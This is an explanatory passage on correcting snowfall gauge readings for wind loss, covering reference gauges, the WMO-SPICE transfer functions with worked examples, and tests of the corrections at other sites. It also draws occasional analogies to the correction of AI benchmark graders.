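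A good reference should not catch a smaller share of the snow when the wind is stronger. Kochendorfer and colleagues call this a key characteristic of the reference in WMO's earlier comparison. A single gauge cannot show whether it meets this requirement, because windy storms may bring more or less snow than calm ones. With two gauges, both should catch nearly everything in calm air, so if the ratio of their catches changes as the wind rises, the wind must be affecting at least one of them. Identifying which one then requires physical theory, and at Caribou Creek the theory gave the wrong prediction.

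A constant ratio can also mislead. *An evaluation of the Wyoming Gauge System for snowfall measurement* (Yang, Kane and colleagues, 2000) found that the catch efficiency of the Wyoming gauge, which sits inside another type of snow fence, did not change with wind speed. But the study measured this efficiency against the DFIR. If the DFIR loses more snow in strong winds, as the Valdai data indicate, a constant ratio means that the Wyoming gauge does too.

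Agreement between similar instruments has the same weakness. At three American sites, Kochendorfer, Meyers and colleagues compared a new fence 4.9 m across with a smaller version of the DFIR that is 7.9 m across. Over more than two years, the totals differed by no more than 1.2% at any site. The new fence can replace the older one, but both slow the wind with rings of slats and could share an error.

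The gauge that catches the most at one site may rank lower at another. In *Comparison of Precipitation Catch Between Nine Measuring Systems*, Hanson, Johnson and Rango report that over seven seasons in Idaho, the Wyoming gauge caught the most and four other systems came within 4% of it. But in WMO's tests at four North American locations, Yang, Kane and colleagues found that the Wyoming gauge caught on average only 80–90% of what the DFIR caught.

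Measuring the snow on the ground is more independent, because no gauge has to catch the flakes. Surveyors measure the snow's depth and density and calculate how much water it contains. Yang, Kane and colleagues found Wyoming gauge readings generally compatible with such surveys in northern Alaska. If the gauge was also 10–20% below the DFIR there, either the surveys were too imprecise to reveal the loss or the snow cover had lost a similar amount. Snow can melt, evaporate or blow away after it lands, and drifts can make the cover uneven.

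Each survey at Caribou Creek combined 50 depth measurements with five density samples along a line through the clearing and the trees on either side. Such data could help decide between the bush gauge and the DFAR. But WMO-SPICE assessed snowfall and snow cover separately, each with its own reference.

The water balance extends this check to a whole river basin. Over a year,

precipitation = runoff + evaporation + change in stored water.

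Suppose hydrologists measure 400 mm of runoff with an uncertainty of 20 mm, estimate 500 mm of evaporation with an uncertainty of 75 mm, and find no change in storage, give or take 30 mm. Precipitation should then be 900 mm. If the errors are independent, its uncertainty is the square root of 20² + 75² + 30², or about 83 mm, which is 9% of the total. This estimate is precise enough to reveal that a gauge network missed 30% of the precipitation, but not to show which of two references that differ by 5% is more accurate.

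Evaporation also has to be measured separately. Hydrologists sometimes calculate it by subtracting runoff and storage from precipitation, but then the balance closes even if the gauge readings are wrong. In mountains, estimating a basin's total from a few gauges is also difficult. Kochendorfer, Earle and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that high-resolution weather models estimate mountain snowfall better than maps made from gauge readings.

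### How good the reference has to be

An imperfect reference can still improve the readings of a much worse gauge, even when nobody knows whether the reference is too high or too low. For example, if the true amount was 12 to 15 mm, correcting the gauge's 4 mm reading to the DFIR's 10 mm reduces the error from 8–11 mm to 2–5 mm. If the fence concentrated the snow and only 9 mm fell, the same correction reduces the error from 5 mm to 1 mm.

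A gauge that already catches 95% of the DFAR amount is harder to improve. Its correction is about 5%, no larger than some of the differences between the DFAR and the bush gauge at Caribou Creek, so the correction could easily make the reading worse. Human labels have a similar limit as a reference for AI graders. They are most useful for correcting a grader that makes many more mistakes than the labelers do.

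## Deriving and applying a gauge correction

A transfer function is a fitted formula that predicts catch efficiency from wind speed and air temperature. Meteorologists fit it at sites with a reference gauge and apply it at stations without one. Researchers had usually fitted such formulas to data from one site, or occasionally two, but *Analysis of single-Alter-shielded and unshielded measurements of mixed and solid precipitation* combined data from eight WMO-SPICE sites. Three were in Canada and one each in Norway, Finland, Switzerland, Spain and the United States.

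Each site had three automatic weighing gauges: one unshielded, one inside a single Alter shield and one inside the double fence (the DFAR). Any error in the DFAR's readings carries over into the formulas. The researchers used data from October to April in both SPICE winters, except at the Spanish site, where the DFAR ran only in the second winter. Average wind speed during precipitation ranged from 1.6 m/s in a Finnish forest clearing to 6.7 m/s on a Norwegian mountain plateau.

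### Selecting the half-hours

The gauges reported every minute. The researchers removed impossible values and sudden jumps, smoothed electronic noise and added up the precipitation in each 30-minute period. Kochendorfer and colleagues had chosen this length in their earlier work on wind-induced errors because wind and temperature stay fairly steady over half an hour. Snow may turn to rain over a longer period, and over a much shorter one a single gust can affect one gauge but not its neighbour.

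A half-hour qualified if the DFAR collected at least 0.25 mm and a separate sensor detected precipitation for at least 60% of the time (18 minutes). The sensor guards against false snowfall, such as a lump of old snow sliding off the rim into the gauge. Any requirement between 50% and 80% selected about the same number of half-hours.

The minimum of 0.25 mm is there because catch efficiency is a ratio, which becomes unstable when the amount in the denominator is small. If the reference gauge reads 0.05 mm too high when 0.10 mm has fallen, the calculated catch efficiency is a third too low. The same error in a fall of 1 mm lowers it by only 5%. A higher minimum reduces this noise but leaves fewer periods to analyse. To find a compromise, Kochendorfer and colleagues raised the minimum in steps of 0.01 mm, using snow data from the American site, and calculated the standard error at each step:

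standard error = *σ* / √*n*,

where *σ* is the scatter of the catch efficiencies around a fitted line and *n* is the number of periods. The standard error was smallest at 0.25 mm.

The SPICE researchers then discarded periods when a fence or building upwind had sheltered a gauge, or when an anemometer had iced up or stuck. At Bratt's Lake they also removed the windiest periods because of blowing snow. They discarded as errors any readings in which an ordinary gauge caught almost twice as much as the DFAR. This left 3,774 half-hours for the unshielded gauge and 3,725 for the shielded one.

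### Why both gauges need a minimum

Setting a minimum reading for the reference gauge alone makes the other gauge seem to catch less than it does. Suppose two identical gauges measure many periods with 0.24 mm of snowfall each, and each gauge reads 0.02 mm too high or too low at random. If the reference gauge has to show at least 0.25 mm, only the periods in which it reads 0.26 mm qualify. In those periods the second gauge reads 0.22 mm or 0.26 mm equally often, averaging 0.24 mm. Its catch efficiency seems to be 0.92, and a formula fitted to these data would add 8% to readings that need no correction.

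The effect matters because many half-hour periods of snow bring close to 0.25 mm. Kochendorfer and colleagues discovered it when they compared the full-sized double fence with a smaller version that catches nearly as much.

Their solution was to set a minimum for the gauge under test too. In the example, requiring 0.25 mm from both gauges leaves only the periods in which both read 0.26 mm, and the catch efficiency is 1, as it should be. An unshielded gauge needs a lower minimum than the reference because it really does catch less. The SPICE researchers calculated it as

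minimum for the gauge under test = median(gauge / DFAR) × 0.25 mm.

They took the median from snowfall at temperatures below −2 °C, with winds of 5 to 9 m/s at a height of 10 m. This gave minimums of 0.06 mm for the unshielded gauge and 0.11 mm for the shielded one, so in such weather the unshielded gauge typically caught about a quarter of the DFAR amount. The earlier study had used data from all kinds of weather and had a minimum of 0.18 mm for the unshielded gauge. That would have excluded many half-hours in which the wind had carried most of the snow away, so the fitted formula would have underestimated the loss.

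Even the lower minimum excludes some real losses. If the DFAR collects 0.25 mm and the unshielded gauge catches a fifth of it, the reading is 0.05 mm and the period is excluded. Periods in which the ordinary gauge records nothing are also excluded, and no transfer function can correct them afterwards. In their 2022 review, Kochendorfer and colleagues report that over two later winters at Bratt's Lake, 62% of the snow fell in periods when the unshielded gauge recorded nothing, and 38% fell in periods when the shielded gauge recorded nothing.

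### Two formulas for catch efficiency

The first formula covers rain, snow and everything between:

CE = exp(−*aU*(1 − arctan(*bT*) + *c*)).

*U* is the wind speed in metres per second, *T* is the air temperature in degrees Celsius, and *a*, *b* and *c* are coefficients fitted to the data. The arctangent is in radians. At a fixed temperature, each additional metre per second of wind reduces the catch by the same proportion, which the expression in brackets determines.

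The equation uses temperature only as a rough guide to how fast the precipitation falls. Temperature enters through the arctangent, which rises smoothly from about −1.57 in severe cold to 1.57 in warm weather. For an unshielded gauge, the expression in brackets is 2.71 at −5 °C, 1.41 at 0 °C and 0.10 at 5 °C. In a 5 m/s wind, these values give catch efficiencies of 0.35, 0.58 and 0.96.

The second formula uses only wind speed:

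CE = *a* × exp(−*bU*) + *c*.

The correction has one set of coefficients for snow, which the researchers defined as precipitation below −2 °C, and another for mixed precipitation between −2 and 2 °C. Above 2 °C, it leaves the reading unchanged. The coefficients below apply to wind speed at the height of the gauge's opening.

| Formula | Gauge | Precipitation | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
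| First | Unshielded | All | 0.0785 | 0.729 | 0.407 |
| First | Single Alter | All | 0.0348 | 1.366 | 0.779 |
| Second | Unshielded | Snow | 0.860 | 0.371 | 0.229 |
| Second | Unshielded | Mixed | 0.641 | 0.236 | 0.356 |
| Second | Single Alter | Snow | 0.728 | 0.230 | 0.336 |
| Second | Single Alter | Mixed | 0.668 | 0.132 | 0.339 |

The second formula's result jumps at the temperature limits. In a 5 m/s wind, it turns an unshielded reading of 1 mm into 1.81 mm at −1.9 °C but 2.75 mm at −2.1 °C, so a small thermometer error can change the result by almost a millimetre. Under the same conditions, the first formula gives 2.52 mm and 2.56 mm. Kochendorfer and colleagues prefer a continuous function of temperature because it avoids these jumps, and because rain turns into dry snow gradually, which makes any fixed limit somewhat arbitrary. The second formula is simpler and easier to compare with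 older studies, which usually treated snow and mixed precipitation separately.

The second formula also gives odd results for snow in an unshielded gauge when the wind is below about 0.3 m/s. Its catch efficiency is then above 1, reaching 0.860 + 0.229 = 1.089 in still air, so the correction reduces the reading.

Many stations measure wind at a height of 10 m, where it is stronger than at the gauge. The researchers provide separate coefficients for that height. At sites without both measurements, they converted between heights by assuming that wind speed is proportional to ln((*z* − *d*)/*z*₀), where *z* is the height above the ground. For a typical site, *d* is 0.4 m and *z*₀ is 0.01 m, so a wind of 7 m/s at 10 m is about 5 m/s at 2 m. Mixing up the two heights can cause a large error. At −5 °C, entering 7 m/s instead of 5 m/s in the first formula turns a reading of 1 mm into 4.4 mm instead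 of 2.9 mm.

### Correcting 1 mm of snow

Suppose an unshielded gauge collects 1 mm of snow at −5 °C, in a wind of 5 m/s at gauge height. For the first formula:

1. *bT* is 0.729 × (−5) = −3.645, and its arctangent is −1.303.
2. The expression in brackets is 1 + 1.303 + 0.407 = 2.710.
3. *aU* is 0.0785 × 5 = 0.3925, and multiplying it by 2.710 gives 1.064.
4. The catch efficiency is exp(−1.064) = 0.345.
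5. The corrected amount is 1 / 0.345 = 2.90 mm.

The second formula gives 0.860 × exp(−1.855) + 0.229 = 0.364 and a corrected amount of 2.75 mm. Both results estimate what a DFAR would have collected. Repeating the calculation for other wind speeds shows where the formulas diverge.

| Wind at gauge height | CE, first formula | Corrected amount | CE, second formula | Corrected amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
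| 1 m/s | 0.808 | 1.24 mm | 0.822 | 1.22 mm |
| 3 m/s | 0.528 | 1.89 mm | 0.512 | 1.95 mm |
| 5 m/s | 0.345 | 2.90 mm | 0.364 | 2.75 mm |
| 7.2 m/s | 0.216 | 4.63 mm | 0.288 | 3.47 mm |

Up to 5 m/s the two corrected amounts differ by no more than about 5%, but at 7.2 m/s the first is a third larger. The catch efficiencies at that speed differ by only 0.07, but dividing by such small efficiencies magnifies the difference. The choice of formula therefore matters most at high wind speeds, where the gauge loses the most and the researchers had few measurements to guide their choice. The two formulas performed about equally well over the whole data set. A more complicated formula with six coefficients, developed by other researchers in Norway, did no better.

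### A limit on wind speed

The strongest half-hour wind in the SPICE data was 20.6 m/s, at the Norwegian site. At that speed and −5 °C, the first formula would correct 1 mm of measured snow to about 80 mm. The second would correct it to at most 4.4 mm, because its catch efficiency cannot fall below *c*, which is 0.229. Few measurements support either figure, since very few half-hours had such strong winds.

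To avoid corrections of this size, the researchers capped the wind speed at 7.2 m/s at gauge height, or 9 m/s at 10 m, because above that they didn't have enough data across the range of temperatures. In stronger winds the user still corrects the reading, but enters 7.2 m/s instead of the actual speed. With this cap, the first formula multiplies an unshielded reading at −5 °C by at most 4.6.

The gauge presumably loses even more snow as the wind rises above 7.2 m/s, so the limit can leave the corrected amount too low. When the researchers lowered the limit to 5 m/s, the corrected unshielded readings at the Swiss site improved from 35% too high to 16% too high on average, but those at the Norwegian site worsened from 7% too low to 23% too low. They concluded that the best limit may depend on the local climate.

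Blowing snow is another reason for caution in strong winds. If snow from the ground has blown into the gauge, the correction multiplies that snow too. In their review, Kochendorfer and colleagues mention stopping the correction above a set snowfall amount as another possible safeguard. They consider the treatment of very windy periods an open research problem.

### Why a small catch efficiency enlarges the error

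The fitted formulas predict the catch efficiency of a single half-hour with a typical error of about 0.2. This figure is roughly the same in light and strong winds, for snow and mixed precipitation, and with or without the shield. The resulting error in millimetres is not the same, because the reading is divided by the catch efficiency. For a reading *R* and a small error *e* in the catch efficiency,

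error in the corrected amount ≈ *R* × *e* / CE².

If a gauge reads 1 mm at a catch efficiency of 0.9, an error of 0.2 in the efficiency changes the corrected amount by about 0.25 mm. At an efficiency of 0.345, the same approximation gives a change of 1.7 mm, but the error is too large for the approximation to be accurate. Dividing 1 mm by the two ends of the efficiency range, 0.545 and 0.145, puts the true amount between 1.8 and 6.9 mm. This range extends 4.0 mm above the estimate of 2.90 mm but only 1.1 mm below it. Because 0.2 is a typical error and not a maximum, the true amount will fall outside this range in some half-hours.

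At 7.2 m/s, the first formula's catch efficiency of 0.216 ± 0.2 gives a corrected snowfall between 2.4 and 62 mm. The upper figure is not credible for half an hour, so a symmetrical error of 0.2 is a poor description when the catch efficiency is close to zero. In the SPICE data, the largest errors after correction often came from windy half-hours when the gauge had caught an unusually large share of the snow, and the correction multiplied a reading that was already nearly right.

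A shield makes the correction smaller and more reliable. In the same weather, 5 m/s and −5 °C, the first formula gives a catch efficiency of 0.57 for a single-Alter gauge, so a reading of 1 mm is corrected to 1.75 mm. An error of 0.2 in the catch efficiency, in either direction, gives a range of 1.3 to 2.7 mm. In the same storm, though, the shielded gauge would collect more than the unshielded one. If the DFAR collects 2.90 mm and the unshielded gauge 1 mm, the shielded gauge should collect about 1.66 mm. Its range after correction is 2.1 to 4.5 mm, less than half as wide as the unshielded gauge's 1.8 to 6.9 mm.

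The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator corrects an AI benchmark by dividing the number of recorded failures by the grader's detection rate. If a grader records 10 failures and never fails a correct answer, a detection rate of 0.345 ± 0.2 means there were between 18 and 69 actual failures.

### Accurate totals and inaccurate half-hours

Before correction, the unshielded gauges at the eight sites read 33.4% too low on average. After correction with the first formula, the average bias was 1.1%. The root-mean-square error of individual half-hour readings fell much less, from about 0.35 to 0.29 mm averaged over the sites.

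Both results follow from how the errors combine. Suppose 2.9 mm of snow falls in each of many half-hours, and the gauge's catch efficiency is 0.145 in half of them and 0.545 in the rest. The gauge reads 0.42 mm or 1.58 mm. Dividing by the average efficiency of 0.345 gives 1.2 mm or 4.6 mm. Every corrected value is far from the true one, but they average 2.9 mm. A transfer function can therefore give an accurate total for the winter even if its values for individual half-hours are inaccurate. The total is accurate only if the average efficiency is right for the site.

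The researchers tested the formulas mainly on the same measurements they used to fit them, which helps explain why the average bias was so close to zero. In the earlier study, Kochendorfer and colleagues checked how much this matters by dividing the data into ten groups, fitting the formula to nine and testing it on the tenth. The errors were almost the same as when they fitted and tested the formula on the same data. This is reassuring about the fitting, but the held-out half-hours came from the same sites, and often the same storms, as the data used for fitting.

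The SPICE researchers also ran a test on 1,312 half-hours of lighter snow and mixed precipitation, which they had left out of the fit because the DFAR collected less than 0.25 mm in each. The second formula reduced the average bias at all four sites, though it often made the readings slightly too high. The root-mean-square error fell at three sites and rose at the windiest one.

Some of the remaining error comes from the gauges themselves. Kochendorfer and colleagues compared identical gauges with identical shields and found typical differences of just under 0.1 mm per half-hour in snow. No formula based on the weather can remove this error, which is large for a snowfall of 0.25 mm. Differences in the shape and fall speed of snowflakes account for more of the scatter.

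A shield reduces errors that a correction cannot. At the five flatter sites, correction reduced the half-hourly error of the unshielded gauges from 0.27 to 0.20 mm. The shielded gauges had an error of 0.18 mm before correction and 0.13 mm after. For measuring a single snowfall, a simple shield alone was therefore slightly better than correction alone. But the uncorrected shielded gauges read too low on average, so their winter totals would be less accurate than the corrected totals of the unshielded gauges.

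Researchers who mainly want accurate totals can fit the formula to totals. Kochendorfer, Earle and colleagues (2020), in *Undercatch adjustments for tipping-bucket gauge measurements of solid precipitation*, chose coefficients that minimised the errors in precipitation accumulated over several seasons, instead of the errors in catch efficiency. This formula performed better than ones fitted in the usual way. The method can also use periods in which the ordinary gauge recorded nothing. The formula cannot correct those periods individually, but it can add more to the other readings to make up for them.

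### Wetting, evaporation and trace amounts

Dividing by catch efficiency corrects only for wind loss. With gauges that observers empty by hand, meteorologists also add estimated amounts for wetting (water that clings to the walls), for evaporation and for precipitation too light to measure. Legates, Yang and colleagues, in *Bias Adjustments to Arctic Precipitation*, use the formula

corrected amount = *K* × (reading + wetting loss + evaporation loss) + trace amount,

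where *K* is 1 divided by the catch efficiency. The wetting and evaporation losses are inside the brackets because that water had already entered the gauge. It was part of the catch, so the wind correction has to apply to it too. If the reading is 1 mm, the wetting loss is 0.15 mm and *K* is 2, the corrected amount is 2.30 mm. Adding the wetting loss after the multiplication would give only 2.15 mm.

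In *Adjustment of Daily Precipitation Data at Barrow and Nome Alaska for 1995–2001*, Benning and Yang (2005) applied this method to two weather stations with the standard American gauge, which is 8 inches across. For each day with measurable precipitation, they added 0.03 mm for wetting loss if it rained and 0.15 mm if it snowed. The loss is larger in winter because observers remove the funnel and measuring tube, melt the snow in the wide outer cylinder and pour the water into the tube, which leaves more water behind on the cylinder's larger surface. Observers usually measured every six hours during precipitation, so adding the loss only once per day is a cautious estimate.

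Benning and Yang did not correct for evaporation. A Russian experiment had found that this gauge loses very little water that way, and they had no local measurements to estimate the loss from. Legates and colleagues did correct for it, but the correction was less than 1% of the annual total across most of the Arctic.

Trace amounts matter more. When observers see precipitation but find less than 0.005 inches (0.127 mm) in the gauge, they record a "T" for trace, which counts as zero in the total. In the Arctic, trace days can make up 50% to 70% of all days with precipitation. Benning and Yang counted each trace day as 0.10 mm.

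For example, suppose that in one month a station records 0.5 mm on each of three snowy days and a trace on 15 other days, and *K* is 1.5. The readings add up to 1.5 mm and the wetting losses to 0.45 mm. Multiplying their sum by 1.5 gives 2.9 mm, and the trace days add another 1.5 mm, for a total of 4.4 mm. The trace correction is larger than the wind correction, which adds about 1.0 mm. It is also uncertain, because studies have used values between 0.05 and 0.15 mm per trace day, which would add between 0.75 and 2.25 mm.

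At Barrow, on Alaska's north coast, where the gauge had an Alter shield, Benning and Yang found that trace amounts added more than the wind correction from March to June. Over a whole year the wind correction was larger, at 30% to 55% of the measured amount. All the corrections together multiplied the annual total by 1.5 to 1.8. Yang, Goodison and colleagues had applied the same types of correction to Barrow readings from 1982 and 1983 in *Accuracy of NWS 8″ standard nonrecording precipitation gauge* (1998), which raised the rain readings by an average of 20% and the snow readings by 90%.

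Meteorologists use the trace correction to replace a zero with a positive amount, which multiplying by a correction factor cannot do. This is reasonable because the observer saw snow falling, even though too little collected in the gauge to measure. By contrast, an AI evaluator whose test records no failures usually has no separate evidence that any occurred.

### Weather records and station records

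A formula fitted to half-hourly data needs the wind speed and temperature during the snowfall, but many older records contain only daily or monthly values. Averaging the wind causes an error because the correction rises more steeply at higher wind speeds. Suppose an unshielded gauge collects 1 mm of snow at 1 m/s and another 1 mm at 5 m/s, both at −5 °C. Correcting the two separately with the first formula gives 1.24 + 2.90 = 4.14 mm. Using the average wind of 3 m/s for both gives 3.79 mm, about 8% less.

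A daily average also includes hours without snow, when the weather may be calmer or warmer. When the SPICE researchers applied their half-hourly formula to 12- and 24-hour totals, the corrected amounts were slightly too low on average. These errors were much smaller than the differences between sites, so they consider the formula suitable for daily records.

Monthly averages cause larger errors, which can go in either direction. Legates and colleagues compared daily and monthly corrections for 1994–2002. At Nome, on Alaska's west coast, daily corrections raised the measured annual average from 492 mm to 650 mm, while monthly ones raised it to 623 mm. At Tórshavn in the Faroe Islands, daily corrections raised it from 1,245 mm to 1,718 mm, while monthly ones raised it to 1,851 mm. A single correction factor for all stations is cruder still. It corrects too little at windy stations and too much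 at calm ones, as Yang, Goodison and colleagues (1998) found in *Adjustment of daily precipitation data at 10 climate stations in Alaska*.

The user also has to know how the gauge was installed. Legates and colleagues had no detailed records for each of their nearly 2,800 stations, so they assumed that every gauge followed its country's standard for height and shielding. Their wind correction for Nome added about 26% to the annual total. Benning and Yang checked with the weather service and learned that the gauge at Nome had no shield and stood on a roof, 4.3 m above the ground. Their wind correction added 100% to 160%, depending on the year.

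The two studies cover nearly the same years and both use formulas from WMO's earlier snow comparison, so their different assumptions about the gauge probably explain much of the gap. The larger correction fits the actual installation better, but it may be too large. The average wind at the gauge was above 6.5 m/s, the limit for those formulas, on 34% of cold-season days with precipitation. Benning and Yang warn that blowing snow may have added to the catch on such days.

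## Testing a gauge correction at other sites

The first SPICE formula left an average bias of only 1.1% in the unshielded gauges, but that average covers eight sites with errors in both directions. *Analysis of single-Alter-shielded and unshielded measurements* reports a standard deviation of 17.5% for the biases that remained at individual sites. If one station reads 20% too high after correction and another reads 20% too low, their average bias is zero even though both records are wrong. This canceling helps someone estimating precipitation across all the sites, but not someone running a single station.

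More years of data from that station won't help much either. The formula uses only wind speed and temperature, so anything else that affects the catch at one place tends to cause a similar error every winter. For example, the local snowflakes may have an unusual shape, or the anemometer may stand in a sheltered corner. These systematic errors look like random scatter when researchers compare many stations. An AI evaluator who reuses a grader's correction on another model takes a similar risk.

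### The same sites in two later winters

In *Evaluation of the WMO Solid Precipitation Intercomparison Experiment (SPICE) transfer functions*, Smith, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the formulas on new data collected at the same eight sites in the winters of 2015–16 and 2016–17. They kept the original coefficients and the wind cap of 7.2 m/s at gauge height. They also included the light snowfall that the original researchers had left out of the fit, because a weather service has to correct everything its gauges record.

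Their main measure was the corrected total as a percentage of the DFAR's total. For snow, the first formula raised the average from 48% to 92% for unshielded gauges and from 61% to 88% for gauges with a single Alter shield. Individual results ranged from 54% to 123%, depending on the site, the gauge and the type of precipitation. For a DFAR total of 200 mm, that range is 108 to 246 mm.

The corrected totals were generally too low at windy sites such as Haukeliseter in Norway and Bratt's Lake in Canada, at 54–83% of the DFAR amount. They were generally too high at calmer sites such as Sodankylä in Finland and Caribou Creek in Canada, at 102–123%. Totals can be too high at a calm site because the formula corrects for a loss that hardly occurs there. At 1 m/s and −5 °C, the first formula puts an unshielded gauge's catch at 81% of the snow. If a gauge in a forest clearing actually catches 95%,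 its corrected total will be 18% too high.

At windy sites, part of the shortfall comes from periods when snow fell but the ordinary gauge recorded none. Smith and colleagues counted the half-hours in which the DFAR measured snow and the ordinary gauge measured nothing.

| Site | Gauge | Half-hours with snow | Half-hours with no reading | Share of DFAR total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratt's Lake | Unshielded | 498 | 376 | 24% |
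| Bratt's Lake | Single Alter | 498 | 285 | 14% |
| Haukeliseter | Unshielded | 1,881 | 966 | 10% |
| Haukeliseter | Single Alter | 1,881 | 860 | 8% |
| Sodankylä | Single Alter | 1,656 | 413 | about 6% |

The shares for Bratt's Lake are well below the 62% and 38% in the 2022 review of snow measurement, probably because the review's figures cover only snow, while these cover all precipitation. Gauges at Bratt's Lake missed a larger share than those at Haukeliseter, and Smith and colleagues suggest this is because the wind deflects the drier snow at Bratt's Lake more easily.

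Smith and colleagues found no clear relationship between a site's average wind and the error that remained after correction. Formigal in Spain, where the wind at a height of 10 m averaged 4 m/s during snow, had results similar to those of Haukeliseter and Bratt's Lake, where it averaged 5.3 and 6.1 m/s. These results don't support adding a second correction that raises the totals at windy sites and lowers them at calm ones.

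The correction also improved totals more reliably than individual readings. For snow in the shielded gauges, the root-mean-square error of the half-hourly amounts rose at four of the eight sites, though only slightly at three of them. At Bratt's Lake, the correction brought the unshielded total closer to the right amount but lowered the share of readings within 0.1 mm of the DFAR by seven percentage points.

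### Opposite errors at two mountain sites

In the original SPICE data, the corrected unshielded gauge read 35% too high at Weissfluhjoch in Switzerland and 7% too low at Haukeliseter in Norway. Lowering the wind cap to 5 m/s more than halved the Swiss excess but more than tripled the Norwegian shortfall.

The reason is that in winds above 5 m/s, the gauge at Weissfluhjoch generally caught a much larger share of the snow than the gauge at any other site. Below that speed, the formulas worked well there. Suppose 10 mm of snow falls at each site at −5 °C, in a wind of 7.2 m/s, and the gauge catches 4 mm at Weissfluhjoch and 2 mm at Haukeliseter. With the usual cap, the first formula multiplies both readings by 4.63, giving 18.5 mm and 9.3 mm. With the lower cap, it multiplies them by 2.90, giving 11.6 mm and 5.8 mm. No single cap can make both results 10 mm, because the two gauges lose different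 shares of the snow at the same wind speed and temperature.

The SPICE researchers suggested several explanations for the result at Weissfluhjoch. The wind may vary so much over the uneven ground that the anemometer did not represent the wind at the gauge. Two anemometers at the site gave significantly different readings in the winter of 2014–15, whatever the wind direction, which supports this idea. If it is right, better wind data might fix the correction without any change to the formula. Alternatively, uneven or vertical winds may have made the DFAR itself read low, in which case some of the apparent 35% excess was snow that really fell.

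Kochendorfer, Nitu and colleagues (2018), in *Testing and development of transfer functions for weighing precipitation gauges in WMO-SPICE*, show how such a site can distort a formula. They fitted a new formula to a large-capacity gauge with a single Alter shield, using data from four sites, and it differed significantly from the general SPICE formula. But 35% of the measurements came from Weissfluhjoch, and when they reduced that share, the new formula became similar to the general one. At two of the other sites, the general formula corrected this gauge better than the formula fitted to the gauge itself, which partly reflected conditions at Weissfluhjoch.

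Mountain sites were generally harder to correct. Correction reduced the average absolute bias in unshielded gauges from 41.5% to 18.0% at the three mountain sites and from 28.4% to 6.5% at the five flatter ones. Formigal, the third mountain site, read too low, like Haukeliseter, so the SPICE researchers could not recommend a general adjustment for mountains.

The errors stayed mostly in the same direction in the later winters. For snow in shielded gauges, Smith and colleagues found a corrected total of 113% at Weissfluhjoch, while the totals at Haukeliseter and Formigal were still too low. An error that persists at one site is a problem for a general formula, but because it persists, a local comparison with a reference gauge could find and remove it.

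### A site that played no part in the fit

All the results so far come from the eight sites that supplied the original data. *Evaluation of Catch Efficiency Transfer Functions for Unshielded and Single-Alter-Shielded Solid Precipitation* (Pierre, Jutras and colleagues, 2019) reports a stricter test of five formulas at Neige, a site in a fir forest 80 km north of Quebec City. None of the formulas had been fitted to data from Neige.

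For the reference measurement, a technician weighed the snow from a manual gauge inside a DFIR fence twice a day. Over four winters this produced 200 usable periods, each with more than 1 mm of snow. The average wind was only 2 m/s, yet the unshielded gauge read 34% below the reference and the shielded gauges 21% below it. Every correction formula raised the readings above the reference.

| Correction | Unshielded | Single Alter |
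|---|---|---|
| None | −34% | −21% |
| WMO's earlier comparison, daily data from three sites | about +6% | about +2% |
| First SPICE formula, half-hourly data | about +5% | about +4% |
| Second SPICE formula, half-hourly data | about +4% | about +5% |
| First SPICE formula, refitted to 12-hour data | about +14% | about +14% |
| Formula from Bratt's Lake alone | not tested | +26% |

The half-hourly SPICE formulas did well at a site that wasn't used to fit them, with errors of about 5%. But they estimate what a DFAR would collect, and in two comparisons elsewhere the DFAR caught 7–8% less than the DFIR. If that difference also holds at Neige, accurate corrections would have given totals below the DFIR's, so the formulas overestimated the wind loss by more than the table shows.

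The formula from Bratt's Lake made the total less accurate than it was without correction. The formula was based on 21 readings from a site where the average wind during snow was above 5 m/s, a speed that almost never occurred at Neige. At 2 m/s it predicts that a shielded gauge will catch 67% of the snow, but the gauges at Neige caught about 80%.

Correction helped the unshielded gauge on nearly every measure that Pierre and colleagues used. The shielded gauges had less room for improvement. The first SPICE formula, fitted to half-hourly data, reduced their average error by 20% but raised their root-mean-square error by 10%. Because root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors, the correction probably improved many readings while making a few much worse.

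Pierre and colleagues also refitted some of the formulas to the Neige data, which cut the root-mean-square error by about 60% for the unshielded gauge and by 15–30% for the shielded ones. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tested the new coefficients on the data used to fit them. The researchers suggest choosing a formula from sites with a similar climate and similar winds. At Neige, this would have excluded the Bratt's Lake formula, the worst of the five, because Bratt's Lake differed most from Neige in wind, temperature, snowfall and climate type taken together.

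### Shields and gauge models

A difference in gauge between a station and the sites used in the fit matters less than a difference in shielding. Kochendorfer and colleagues tested three unshielded weighing gauges from other manufacturers, with openings of 324 to 500 square centimetres. They fitted a separate formula to each and compared the results with those of the general SPICE formula. The differences were not statistically significant, so they recommend the general formula for all three.

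One of these gauges also came with the manufacturer's own shield, which is smaller than an Alter shield and has fixed metal slats. After correction with the Alter formula, this gauge's readings were still too low, especially at Bratt's Lake, so the researchers had to fit a new formula. A user therefore needs to know the type of shield, not only whether the gauge has one.

The gauge model does affect random error. At the American site, Marshall in Colorado, the half-hourly error of the large-capacity gauge was about 0.25 mm, compared with 0.15 mm for a smaller version from the same maker. A correction for wind loss cannot remove this extra noise.

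Gauges with better shields lost less snow and were also more accurate after correction, because errors in the correction formula matter less when less snow is missing. The researchers were especially impressed by the Belfort double-Alter shield, which has two rings of slats, the outer one 2.4 m across. Its slats are longer than those of a standard double-Alter shield, and gaps make up 30% of its surface instead of 50%. Without correction, gauges inside it read 5.4% below the DFAR on average.

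Large shields are expensive, though. At Weissfluhjoch, a helicopter had to fly in the DFAR in eight sections. Many weather services will go on using unshielded gauges and correcting the readings. In the later SPICE winters, unshielded gauges ended up with 92% of the DFAR's snow and shielded ones with only 88%. But the unshielded gauges had larger half-hourly errors and missed more snowfall completely, so Smith and colleagues still favour more shielding.

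### Correcting the world's rainfall and a Spanish snowstorm

Large networks have thousands of gauges but very few references, so their operators cannot check most of the corrected values. Adam and Lettenmaier (2003), in *Adjustment of Global Gridded Precipitation for Systematic Bias*, corrected monthly precipitation for all land outside Antarctica. They used formulas from WMO's earlier snow comparison to estimate an average catch ratio for each place and calendar month. The adjustment raised estimated average precipitation over land by 11.7%.

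Adam and Lettenmaier warn against using their adjustment for climate-change studies. A fixed ratio for each month does not account for a change from snow to rain. Suppose a place receives 100 mm every March. At first it all falls as snow, and the gauge catches half. Decades later it all falls as rain, and the gauge catches 95%. The readings rise from 50 to 95 mm although the precipitation has not changed. Dividing both by the average ratio of 0.725 gives 69 and 131 mm. This corrects the average to 100 mm but increases the false rise from 45 to 62 mm.

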